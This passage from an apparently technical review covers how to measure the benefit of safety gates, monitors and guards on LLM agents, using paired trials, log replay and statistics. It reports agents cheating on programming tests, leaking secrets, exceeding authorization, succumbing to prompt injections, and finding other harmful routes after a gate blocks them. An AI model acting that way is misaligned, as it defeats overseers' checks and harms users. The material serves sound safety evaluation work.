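AGENTGUARD changed what the agent did and made it safer, but an overseer can change an agent's behavior without making it safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied overseers that predict the consequences of an action before it takes effect, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In an unguarded arm, the agent had no predictor. In an advice arm, it could consult one and ignore the answer. In a gate arm, the system sent back any action with unacceptable predicted consequences, and the agent had to revise it.

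The table shows how scores on digital workflows changed relative to the unguarded arm, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within its permitted tools, resources and information flows.

| Agent | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Task completion, advice | Task completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.4 | +8.3 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +0.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
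| GLM-5.3-Flash | −1.9 | +10.1 | −1.5 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +2.6 | +5.8 | −6.5 | −4.7 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four agents, but the amount of completed work they lost varied widely. The advice raised the score for two agents and lowered it for the other two. On simulated household tasks, even the gate was unreliable. The share of tasks finished with confirmed safety rose by 12.6 percentage points for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but fell by 7.1 for GLM-5.3-Flash, 1.5 for GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent on the digital workflows.

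In the advice arm, agents on the digital workflows changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, depending on the model, but the rate at which they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one was only 0% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues calculate these rates over different sets of events, so the ratio of the two rates has no clear meaning. Still, a developer who counted changed actions as a sign of protection would have been misled.

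Some of the smaller differences in these results may have nothing to do with the predictor. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it, so its advice arm should have matched its unguarded arm, apart from any effect of having the tool available. But the advice arm's rate of confirmed safe success was 5.5 points lower. Zhao and colleagues also measured Qwen3.5-27B without a predictor three times, and its safety scores on the digital workflows were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Running the baseline twice is an easy way to measure how much results can differ between identical arms.

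By that standard, the gate's gains of 8.3 and 10.1 points look real, while Gemini's 2.7 could be noise. The harm from advice also looks real for Qwen, whose safety score fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three predictors the researchers tried.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. In runs with Qwen behind the gate, they replaced the explanation that came with each decision with irrelevant text. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that the agent was not using the predictions faithfully. However, the gate's judgments of which actions were risky did not change, so the refusals alone could explain the safety score. The explanations may mainly have helped the agent find another way to finish the job.

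When the researchers reversed the risk judgments as well, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. Presumably an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. A paired experiment could therefore add a third arm, in which a sham gate refuses the same number of actions as the real one, but at random. If the agent is no safer with the real gate than with the sham, the real gate's benefit comes from obstructing the agent rather than recognising danger.

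### Two ways to reach zero violations

Two arms can also have identical harm rates for different reasons. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to work on it. A specialist in the same organisation can do the job, but one elsewhere would do it better, and sending the file out requires approval or an authorized clean-up. Four models each worked through 96 versions of this scenario, giving 384 episodes for each form of oversight, and code determined whether a violation had occurred.

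Without any rule or guard, the agents broke the restriction in 46 episodes. With a detailed rule in the prompt, they never broke it or tried to. With a guard that checked each action against the file's original permissions, they tried in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped every attempt. In 44 of those episodes, the agent went on to finish the task properly. The rule and the guard each have a marginal benefit of 12 percentage points, and the number of properly completed tasks is almost the same, at 365 with the rule and 367 with the guard.

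It still matters to an operator whether the prompt or the guard is preventing violations. The prompt protects the file only while the agent obeys it, so violations could return with a new model. The guard doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, but it needs an accurate record of what is allowed. Abdullah X also tested a guard with a less reliable record, and violations occurred in 22 of 384 episodes. In 8 of those 22, the guard had already blocked the agent at least once.

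The arms differ in what the agent knows as well as in what the system enforces, a limitation that Abdullah X acknowledges. The guarded agent knew that a guard was checking its actions, which might have deterred it. There is little sign of this, since it attempted violations in about as many episodes as the unrestricted agent committed them. A cleaner design would have four arms, with neither the rule nor the guard, the rule alone, an unannounced guard alone, and both. It would show how much of the effect comes from informing the agent, how much comes from enforcement, and whether the two overlap.

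### When the arms differ in more than the guard

A difference between the arms other than the overseer is a *confounder* if it could also affect the outcome. A correction to *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily confounders enter a comparison that looks carefully paired. *MCPHunt* measures how often agents copy passwords and other secrets from one place to another during routine work. Li, Sun and colleagues tested a guard that tracks the secrets an agent has read and blocks attempts to write them elsewhere. Across 387 pairs of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched by task and environment, 40.1% of runs were unsafe without the guard and 4.7% with it.

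According to the correction, Li and colleagues collected the unguarded runs in April 2026 and the guarded runs in July, using different versions of their code. The wording of the task also differed in 345 of the 387 pairs. They now describe the 35.4-percentage-point drop as an observed difference, not an estimate of the guard's effect. They also withdrew an earlier account that presented the result as a simulation on recorded runs from five models and claimed that the guard did not reduce useful work. They could find no data or code that reproduced those claims.

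Another experiment in the same paper shows how much wording can matter. Without a guard, detailed privacy instructions lowered the rate of copied secrets for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 47.2% to 12.0%, a drop of 35.2 points, which is almost exactly the difference between the guarded and unguarded runs. Nothing suggests that the rewording of the 345 tasks added instructions of this kind, so its effect was probably much smaller. But it could still have been substantial, and testing more pairs would not have settled the question, because they would have had the same problem.

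Li and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which the runs with and without the guard took place on the same day and used identical wording. It covered 39 pairs of runs in which the agent moved information from a web browser into local storage, the route on which secrets leaked most often. The share of unsafe runs was 79.5% without the guard and 51.3% with it. In 12 of the 13 pairs where only one run was unsafe, it was the run without the guard. Task success was 76.9% without the guard and 79.5% with it.

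The remaining rate of 51.3% is much higher than the 4.7% in the larger comparison, but most of that gap comes from the choice of tasks. On the browser tasks alone, the guarded runs in the larger comparison were unsafe 46.2% of the time. The first figures cannot establish how well the guard works, but the correction does not show that it works less well than they suggested. The smaller comparison is much better evidence, although its two arms ran one after the other and on different versions of the code. Alternating the arms on a single version would have removed the version difference and most of the timing difference without adding any runs.

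## Estimating the difference from logs of past runs

Running every task in two arms is expensive, and a live trial of a new gate exposes real users to the gate's errors. A company that operates an agent usually has thousands of recorded episodes, including the agent's tool calls, the monitor's scores and the outcomes. It may want to use those records to estimate which actions a proposed gate would have blocked and how much harm that would have prevented. An insurer or auditor might want to do the same, since neither can easily run experiments on someone else's agent.

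Applying a new gate to recorded episodes is called *replay*. How well it works depends mainly on what the gate does after it blocks something. If the gate ends the episode, a good log can contain nearly all of what you need to estimate the difference. If the gate lets the agent try again, the log doesn't include what the agent would do next, and guesses about that can be badly wrong.

### Replaying a gate up to its first block

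Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out the method for logs in which a monitor scored every action and no gate blocked any. The evaluator applies the new gate's rule to the recorded scores, one action at a time, and stops at the first action that the gate would have blocked. Up to that point the agent would have done just what the log records. Each episode then belongs to one of three groups:

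- *Agreeing* episodes contain nothing that the gate would have blocked, so their recorded outcomes stand.
- *Stopped* episodes are those that the gate would have ended. Any harm before the block remains, and any harm from the blocked action onward disappears.
- *Continuing* episodes are those in which the gate would have refused an action and let the agent carry on. The rest of the recording no longer applies, because the agent would have seen a refusal and might have done something else.

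The harm rate with the gate is then

(harmful agreeing episodes + stopped episodes with harm before the stop + harmful continuing episodes) / all episodes

The log's own harm rate is the baseline, so subtracting one from the other gives the marginal benefit.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented episode of four actions, which the monitor scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The gate blocks anything above 0.94, so it would have allowed the first two actions and blocked the third. What we can conclude depends on where the harm was and on what the gate does next:

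| Harm in the recorded episode | Gate ends the episode | Gate lets the agent retry |
|---|---|---|
| At the second action | Harm remains | Harm remains |
| At the third or fourth action | Harm prevented | Unknown |
| None | No harm | Unknown |

The bottom right cell is easy to overlook, but a refusal can introduce harm into an episode that had none.

### What replay assumes

Replay depends on two assumptions that no log can confirm. The first is that everything except the gate, including the model, tools, users and sampling settings, stays as it was when the company recorded the log. If a provider updates the model without changing its name, the old episodes may no longer represent what the agent does. The second is that the agent behaves as it did in the log until the gate first acts, which may not be true if somebody has told it that the gate exists.

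Changing the model violates the first assumption. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues gave a different model the logged inputs and random seeds from 99 episodes, it reproduced none of them, so replay couldn't show how much harm the new model would cause. A company that upgrades its agent therefore can't use the old log to estimate how much its gate adds to the new one.

Estimating the effect of a gate that ends the episode requires a further assumption about what happens after a stop. Zhao, Xu and colleagues count a stopped episode as a failed task, keep any harm already done, and add none afterwards. This may understate the harm if stopping leaves a database half moved. In one log of 1,000 episodes, replay gave an estimated harm rate of 3.9% with such a gate, which would have stopped 372 episodes before any harm occurred. If each of those stops led to harm with probability p, the harm rate would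 be 0.039 + 0.372p, which exceeds 10% when p is above about 0.16.

Under these assumptions, replay predicted live results fairly well for gates that end the episode. In the same experiment, the predicted harm rate was 3.9%, and 1,000 live runs had a rate of 3.0%. The researchers had declared in advance that a difference of up to 3 percentage points would count as a match, which is a loose standard for rates this low. A test with a simulated airline booking agent is more convincing. The ungated agent broke the airline's rules in 51.2% of 1,200 episodes. Replay predicted that the gate would lower this to 46.3%, and live runs gave 46.2%, a drop of about 5 points in both cases.

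A log in which every action ran can be used to evaluate a stricter gate, but a log from a strict gate can't be used in the same way to evaluate a looser one, because it doesn't record what the refused actions would have done. This makes it hard to measure how much harm an existing gate prevents, since that requires a comparison with the agent running without the gate, which the gate's log doesn't contain.

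### Recording when the harm happened

In the invented episode, stopping the agent at its third action prevents harm at the fourth action but not at the second. If the log records only "harm occurred", the evaluator can't tell when the harm happened and has to allow for the worse case.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of not knowing when each harm happened, using 300 logged episodes in which an agent typed commands into a sandboxed bash shell. They calculated a *certified ceiling*, the highest harm rate with the gate that was consistent with the log at 95% confidence. With the timing of each harm, 12 episodes counted as harmful and the ceiling was 0.064. Without the timing, 37 counted as harmful and the ceiling was 0.159, about two and a half times as high.

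A longer log reduces the sampling error but does not solve this problem, because each new episode with undated harm is as ambiguous as the old ones. On the 1,000-episode log, the ceilings were 0.051 with timing and 0.111 without. For the airline agent, the ceiling without timing was 0.511, almost the same as the ungated harm rate of 0.512, so the benefit of the gate that could have been certified from that log was almost zero.

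Researchers can sometimes work out later when harm occurred. The airline's database depended only on the sequence of tool calls, so the researchers reran their checking code over the logged calls and dated the harm in all 1,200 episodes. This method works only if code can detect the harm and the log keeps every call in full. Working out when an agent first misled a customer would be much harder.

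### Gates that let the agent try again

Many guardrails, including those of *GuardianAgentBench* and of Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, let the agent retry after a refusal. A log of runs without a guardrail contains no refusals, so it gives no direct evidence of how the agent would respond to one.

An agent's response to a refusal can vary a lot, and even the wording of the refusal affects it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compared a bare denial with one that explained which requirement the agent had not met, such as getting the user's confirmation. After a bare denial, agents met the requirement and successfully repeated the call for 5.5% of denied actions. With the explanation, this rose to 9.1%, and total blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Refusals can also cause more refusals. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes a gate whose interventions caused errors that would not appear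 in a log of ungated runs. The gate treated those errors as grounds for blocking the agent's next attempts, which led to bursts of blocking and fewer completed tasks.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested how much of this uncertainty remains when a log is available. They recorded 7,200 ungated episodes of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model working in the bash sandbox. The agent caused harm in 34.45% of episodes, where harm meant using the network, giving itself extra privileges, or changing or destroying files outside its working folders. They then considered two gates, each allowing two retries. Gate 1 would have blocked something in 1,032 episodes (14%), and gate 2, which had a stricter threshold, in 2,929 (41%).

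For gate 2, the calculation starts with the 4,271 agreeing episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92 episodes the first block came at the last permitted step, so there was no time for a retry and the outcome was also settled. Harm had already occurred in 23 of these. That leaves 2,837 episodes in which the agent would have carried on after a refusal. If it did harm in every one of them, the harm rate would be

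(387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200 = 0.451

If the agent instead gave up after each refusal, only harm done before the blocks would count, and the rate would be 0.100. Both extremes are consistent with the log. Since the baseline is 0.3445, the effect of gate 2 could be anywhere from preventing harm in 24 of every 100 episodes to adding harm in 11. The harm rate for gate 1 is between 0.244 and 0.345, so its benefit could be anything from zero to 10 percentage points.

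To narrow this down, the researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox before every action with a more than minimal risk score. They restored the copy from just before each episode's first block, showed the agent the refusal, and let it continue with the gate active. For gate 2, 730 of the 2,837 continuing episodes turned out harmful, which gives

(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 0.158

They finalized these predictions before looking at the results of running both gates live on the same 7,200 tasks. The table also includes two shortcuts that an evaluator without saved copies might try.

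| Method | Gate 1: harm rate | Gate 1: benefit | Gate 2: harm rate | Gate 2: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live runs | 0.288 | 5.7 points | 0.165 | 17.9 points |
| Log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0 to 10 points | 0.100 to 0.451 | −11 to 24 points |
| Log plus reruns of blocked episodes | 0.279 | 6.5 points | 0.158 | 18.6 points |
| Treat every block as the end of the episode | 0.2445 | 10.0 points | 0.100 | 24.4 points |
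| Delete blocked actions and keep the rest of the recording | 0.311 | 3.4 points | 0.190 | 15.4 points |

Treating every block as the end of the episode assumes that a blocked agent does no further harm. This shortcut would have overstated gate 1's benefit by about three quarters and gate 2's by about a third. For gate 2, the difference between the shortcut and the reruns is about 420 episodes in which the agent did nothing harmful before the block but did something harmful after it.

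Mistakes of this size can reverse a decision. Zhao, Xu and colleagues would approve a gate only if harm was at most 25% and task success was at least 37%, each with 95% confidence. The live runs and the reruns both led to approving gate 2 and rejecting gate 1. The shortcut's figures, taken at face value, would have led to the opposite decisions. The shortcut put gate 1's harm just below the limit, and it put gate 2's task success at only 33.4% because it counted every retry as a failed task.

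The reruns overstated the benefit by 0.8 points for gate 1 and 0.7 for gate 2, within the 1.5 points that the researchers had allowed. In two further tests, with a smaller bash agent and the airline agent, live harm was 0.1 points higher than the reruns predicted each time. Four small errors in the same direction might be a coincidence, but it would be sensible to treat such estimates as slightly optimistic.

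### When reruns are practical

Reruns only work if the restored copy behaves like the original. An error in the reruns' harm rate changes the overall estimate by at most that error times the share of episodes rerun, so restoration errors matter less when few episodes need a rerun. With gate 2, an error of 5 percentage points in the reruns would shift the total by about 2 percentage points.

Restoring a sandbox mostly means copying files, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues checked only that the files matched. An agent in a real company may have sent emails or changed records in systems that nobody can restore. The results will then probably mix reruns with guesses, and it helps to label which is which. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, has a template for this. For each alternative branch, the template lists the recorded episode, the turn where the branch departs from it and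 the saved state, and labels the result as executed, validated or estimated.

Saved copies also take up space, and a company may not know in advance which gate it will want to test. A gate with a fixed threshold can only make its first block at an action that scores higher than every action before it, so saving a copy only when the score reaches a new high covers every threshold. In the four-action episode, the last action scored 0.30 and could not be the first one blocked, because any threshold low enough to block it would already have blocked the earlier action that scored 0.97. In the 7,200-episode test, saving only at new highs would have cut the number of copies from 16,456 to 6,332 and the storage from 441 to 173 gigabytes.

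The reruns would save money only if the log already existed. They took 31,706 calls to the agent, about half as many as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably. But recording the log took another 102,779 calls, so a company without a log would have spent about half as much on the live test as on recording the log and doing the reruns. With only the live test, though, it would have had no ungated runs, and so no baseline for calculating the benefit.

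Longer tasks leave more episodes to rerun because each action gives the gate another chance to step in. In a log with up to 40 actions per episode, the share of episodes that matched what a retry gate would have done fell from 77% after the first action to 57% by the end. Based on the log alone, the rate of harm with that gate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 47%.

The agent's randomness also limits what a rerun can establish about a single episode. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) emphasises that changing one step and running the agent forward gives a distribution of outcomes, because the agent samples each later action afresh. One rerun per episode is enough to estimate an average over thousands of episodes. But to find out whether a gate would have prevented a particular accident, an investigator has to rerun that episode many times, and the answer will be a probability.

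### Identical logs, different benefits

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that even a very large log, combined with a thorough test of the monitor, does not make reruns unnecessary. Two systems can behave identically without a gate and have the same detection curve (the monitor's false-hold rate at each possible miss rate), yet respond differently once a gate starts blocking.

Ray's proof uses two systems with two-step episodes, illustrated here with made-up numbers. In both systems, the first proposal is harmful in 10% of episodes. If the first proposal goes through, the second is always harmless. The monitor gives every action the same score, so a gate has to treat all first proposals alike. Suppose the gate blocks them all. In system A, the agent then proposes something harmless, but in system B, it looks for another way to reach its goal, and its second proposal is harmful 30%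 of the time.

| Expected result in 1,000 episodes | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes with no gate | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful episodes if the gate blocks only the first proposal | 0 | 300 |
| Marginal benefit | 10 points | −20 points |
| False holds needed to prevent all harm | 900 | 1,600 |

The ungated logs of systems A and B have the same statistics however many episodes they contain, so no calculation from those logs and the monitor's scores can determine which system produced them. Yet the same gate is useful in A and dangerous in B. To make B safe, the gate would also have to block every second proposal, which would add 700 false holds.

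A monitor that gives every action the same score is useless, and a better one would catch some of system B's second attempts. But the better monitor's detection curve comes from actions that agents propose when nothing has blocked them, and actions proposed after a refusal may be harder or easier to recognise. This problem doesn't arise if blocking an action doesn't affect later proposals, or if the gate ends the episode and stopping does no harm.

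Ray also ran an agent with and without gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. The agent was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In one gate, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the agent's tool calls, and in the other, the judge was the same model as the agent. On 389 tasks run in each condition, the results were:

| | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
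|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded only without the gate | 34 | 29 |
| Attack succeeded only with the gate | 5 | 22 |
| Marginal benefit | 7.5 points | 1.8 points |

The gate with the smaller judge clearly helped, but in a larger run it blocked 78% of all tool calls and lowered task success from 25% to 18%. The other gate's gains and losses were too close to tell whether it had any net effect. A log of runs without a gate can show which attacks a gate might stop, but not which attacks would succeed only with the gate present.

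Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking sends the agent down new paths. That is probably true of some, but others may have succeeded by chance. In an earlier run on the same 389 tasks, 45 attacks succeeded against the ungated agent, compared with 38 in this one. On the travel tasks in that earlier run, the gate with the larger judge never blocked a call, yet 9 attacks succeeded with it and 8 without it. Comparing a second ungated run with the first, task by task, would have shown how many outcomes to expect to differ by chance alone. The mathematical result does not depend on these experiments.

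### Telling the agent about the gate

Replay also assumes that the agent does not know about the gate, but a company may have good reasons to tell it. To test the effect of telling the agent, Zhao, Xu and colleagues ran 400 tasks with no gate, with an unannounced gate that ended the episode at its first block, and with the same gate announced in the agent's prompt. The unannounced gate stopped 153 episodes, close to the 152 that replay predicted, while the announced gate stopped 181.

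So the announcement made the agent more likely to trigger the gate, the opposite of deterrence. The experiment doesn't show why. The agent may have reacted to the idea of being checked, or the extra text in the prompt may have changed its behaviour for an unrelated reason. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes in all three conditions, so the experiment shows no sign that the announcement affected safety, but it also found no benefit that the announcement could have increased or reduced.

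In another setting, an announcement strongly deterred cheating without a gate. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. With one more sentence in the prompt, saying that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, it cheated on 8. Its success rate on solvable versions of the tasks did not change.

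Other sentences in the prompt reduced cheating at least as much. Cheating fell to 6 tasks when the prompt promised a human review, to 6 when it mentioned only that the session was recorded, and to 1 when it told the model not to write special cases for the tests. Since the plain instruction had the largest effect, the announcements may have worked partly by reminding the model what the user wanted, rather than through concern about being caught.

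Announcements do not affect every kind of behaviour. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged hints included in the questions. Telling the models that someone was observing their reasoning raised the rate of acknowledgement only from 20.7% to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

If a company announces a new monitor and harm then falls, the cause could be the monitor, the announcement or both. Replaying old logs would miss any deterrent effect of the announcement, while a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that effect to the monitor. Running some episodes with the announcement but no monitor would separate the two.

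## Sample size, rare harms and errors in the labels

An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so two identical systems will rarely cause the same number of harms. Before crediting an architecture with a lower harm rate, an evaluator has to check whether chance could explain the difference. This is hard when harm is rare, because detecting a small difference can take thousands of episodes and wrong labels can easily outnumber real harms.

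### McNemar's test

Suppose an evaluation runs each of n tasks with and without oversight. Harm occurs only without oversight in b tasks and only with oversight in c tasks. The estimated marginal benefit of oversight is then (b − c)/n. The other tasks have the same outcome in both arms, so they count towards n but give no information about which system is safer.

If oversight made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either system, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

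χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If there is no real difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the classifier alone blocked 800 of the dangerous commands and the person alone blocked 6. The statistic is 794²/806, or about 782, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For Ray's gate with the larger judge, the split was 29 to 22 and the statistic is 0.96, well below 3.84.

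With few discordant pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, gives the formula:

p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses), capped at 1

Here p is the probability of a split at least this uneven if there is no real difference. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) notes in a comparison of memory systems that with 17 discordant pairs, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is 13 to 4 or more uneven. With five discordant pairs, even a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.06, so an experiment with five or fewer can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however many tasks it includes.

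A small p doesn't mean a large benefit, so the evaluator should also report a confidence interval. The standard error of the marginal benefit is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In the invented example with 1,000 tasks, 30 harms prevented and 2 introduced, the benefit is 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 3.9.

### Repeated runs of the same task

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten runs of the same task are not. If the agent falls for a task's trap nearly every time, the last nine runs add little information beyond the first.

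Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents exceed their instructions less often when doing so causes direct harm. They wrote 91 pairs of scenarios, one with such harm and one without, and ran each pair with 24 combinations of model, reasoning setting and agent software. Agents exceeded their instructions in 17.9% of the runs with harm and 20.8% of the runs without. The strength of the evidence for a difference depends heavily on what counts as one observation. Treating the 2,184 matched pairs of runs as independent gives p = 0.002, while treating each pair of scenarios as one observation gives p = 0.12.

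They also ran 30 of their tasks three times with every combination. The agent finished the task within its instructions in 75.7% of runs, and all three runs succeeded 63.6% of the time. If every run had the same independent chance of success, all three would succeed only about 43% of the time. The actual rate was higher because agents tended to repeat their successes and failures.

The *design effect* measures how much information such repetition costs:

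design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports an experiment with ten runs for each of 36 facts and an intraclass correlation of only 0.077. The design effect was still 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. In a paired experiment, ρ should be calculated from the differences between the arms, because a task's danger cancels out when it is the same in both arms.

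More repeats can't make up for having few tasks. If ρ is 0.2, 100 tasks with ten runs each give about as much information as 357 independent runs, and even unlimited repeats would give only as much as 500. The simplest correct analysis is to average the runs to get one difference per task, then test those differences. Another method, the cluster bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks with all their runs. The AGENTGUARD result remains highly significant when analyzed by task. In that comparison, 41 tasks were abnormal only without the rules and 3 only with them, which gives a McNemar statistic of 32.8.

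### How many episodes a comparison needs

A common standard is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size with a test at the 5% level. If the two arms use separate, independent episodes, the number needed per arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 episodes per arm. Rarer harms need far more. Halving a rate of 1% takes about 4,670 per arm, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates, and halving a rate of 0.2% takes about 23,500.

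Running the same tasks in both arms can reduce this. The number of tasks needed is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [u + v − (u − v)²] / (u − v)²

where u is the share of tasks in which oversight prevents harm and v is the share in which it introduces harm. For the same fall from 2% to 1%, the result depends heavily on how often oversight introduces harm:

| Harm prevented | Harm introduced | Tasks needed | Total episodes |
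|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% of tasks | None | 780 | 1,560 |
| 1.5% of tasks | 0.5% of tasks | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 1.98% of tasks | 0.98% of tasks | 2,300 | 4,600 |

In the last row, the outcomes in the two arms are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the sample size needed. The first row is the best case, with about eight discordant pairs that all favour oversight. At least six such pairs are needed to reach significance at the 5% level.

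Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two approaches using five language models that had answered the same questions from four benchmarks. Pairing the models on each benchmark gave 40 comparisons. The paired formula needed fewer questions, by a median factor of 2.15. The saving may be smaller for agents, whose outcomes can vary more between runs. Kotawala also warns against multiplying an ordinary sample-size calculator's answer by 1 minus the correlation between the arms. With three of the five tools examined, this gave 515 questions for a comparison that needed 1,028.

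### When no harm occurs

Evaluations of a guarded agent often end with no harm at all, but that doesn't mean that the harm rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of no harm in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

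p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). For example, a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on the same test 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 3,000 harmless results.

One such result comes from Retinraj's study of what agents do when a tool call times out and they can't tell whether it took effect. For example, an agent sending an invoice may receive an error message in which an attacker suggests a different address. Retinraj tested a gate that allows a retry only if it matches the original request and the agent has confirmed that the original didn't go through.

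Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, completed 288 episodes without proposing a single unauthorised action. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1%. But half of the episodes contained no attack, and half of those with an attack had the gate switched on. The episodes also came from only 24 tasks, which Retinraj had built from eight templates. The bound therefore depends on what counts as an independent trial:

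| Independent trials | Number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 288 | 1.0% |
| Episodes with an attack | 144 | 2.1% |
| Episodes with an attack and no gate | 72 | 4.1% |
| Tasks | 24 | 11.7% |
| Templates | 8 | 31.2% |

The last two rows are worst cases, in which every episode from the same task or template has the same outcome. The true figure probably lies between these and the 4.1%, but the data can't show where. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that the correlation within clusters can't be estimated when every outcome is the same.

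In another part of the study, accounting for clustering changed the conclusion. Retinraj compared how often the model GPT-6 Luna completed an interrupted job after a neutral message and after a malicious one. With one version of the instructions, 10 pairs favoured the neutral message and 2 favoured the malicious one. The p-value is 0.04 if the pairs are independent, but 0.12 when they are analysed by task and 0.38 when they are analysed by template.

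As in the Jev-Guard experiment, the unguarded agent committed no violations, so the 288 episodes don't measure how well the gate works. A gate can't prevent more harm than the agent would cause without it, so if the 72 unguarded attack episodes were independent, the gate's benefit on such tasks is at most 4.1 percentage points. Retinraj therefore gives the gate no credit. Three Claude models also made no unauthorised proposals in 324 further episodes with stronger attacks.

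The scoring software detected the harm when Retinraj ran a script that carried out the attackers' requests, so the software did not cause the zeros. One possible reason for them is that the instructions spelled out the safe way to recover.

### Errors in the labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. But a language model often judges whether an episode was harmful, and when harm is rare, most of the episodes it labels harmful can be harmless even if its error rate is small.

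Suppose the judge recognises every harmful episode but wrongly marks 2% of safe ones as harmful. If 1% of episodes are really harmful, the measured rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.98%, and two thirds of the marked episodes are safe. This is how the errors affect the comparison between a 2% baseline and a 1% rate with oversight:

| | Correct labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline harm rate | 2.0% | 3.96% |
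| Harm rate with oversight | 1.0% | 2.98% |
| Marginal benefit | 1.0 point | 0.98 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Episodes needed per arm | 2,300 | 5,500 |

The marginal benefit barely changes because the false harms mostly cancel, but the risk ratio is badly wrong and the experiment needs more than twice as many episodes. The estimate of the benefit is reliable only if the judge is equally accurate in both arms. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 3% of the safe episodes with oversight as harmful, perhaps because a series of refusals looks suspicious. The measured harm rate with oversight becomes 3.97%, and the experiment no longer shows a benefit.

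An error rate of 2% may be optimistic. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a language model reviewing agents' records flagged 81.5% of unsafe episodes and 11.8% of safe ones. At a true harm rate of 1%, that reviewer would flag 12.5% of all episodes, and fewer than 7% of the flagged episodes would be harmful.

Judges also miss harms, partly because they see only some of the evidence. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compares judging an agent's record with judging the state the agent left its environment in. In one case the agent replaced a user's card with a decoy, but the record showed only an ordinary write. In others the agent complied with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged, so only the record revealed the harm. If a judge misses half the harms in both arms and makes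 no other errors, the measured benefit is half the true benefit.

A second judge helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), Xu reports that two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in a benchmark on leaks of customer data. The leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which was an unintended clue. The coin-toss calculation used in McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.00003 for this split. Fixing the benchmark overturned three of Xu's findings.

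### Correcting the labels with a random audit

If the judge's error rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true harm rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

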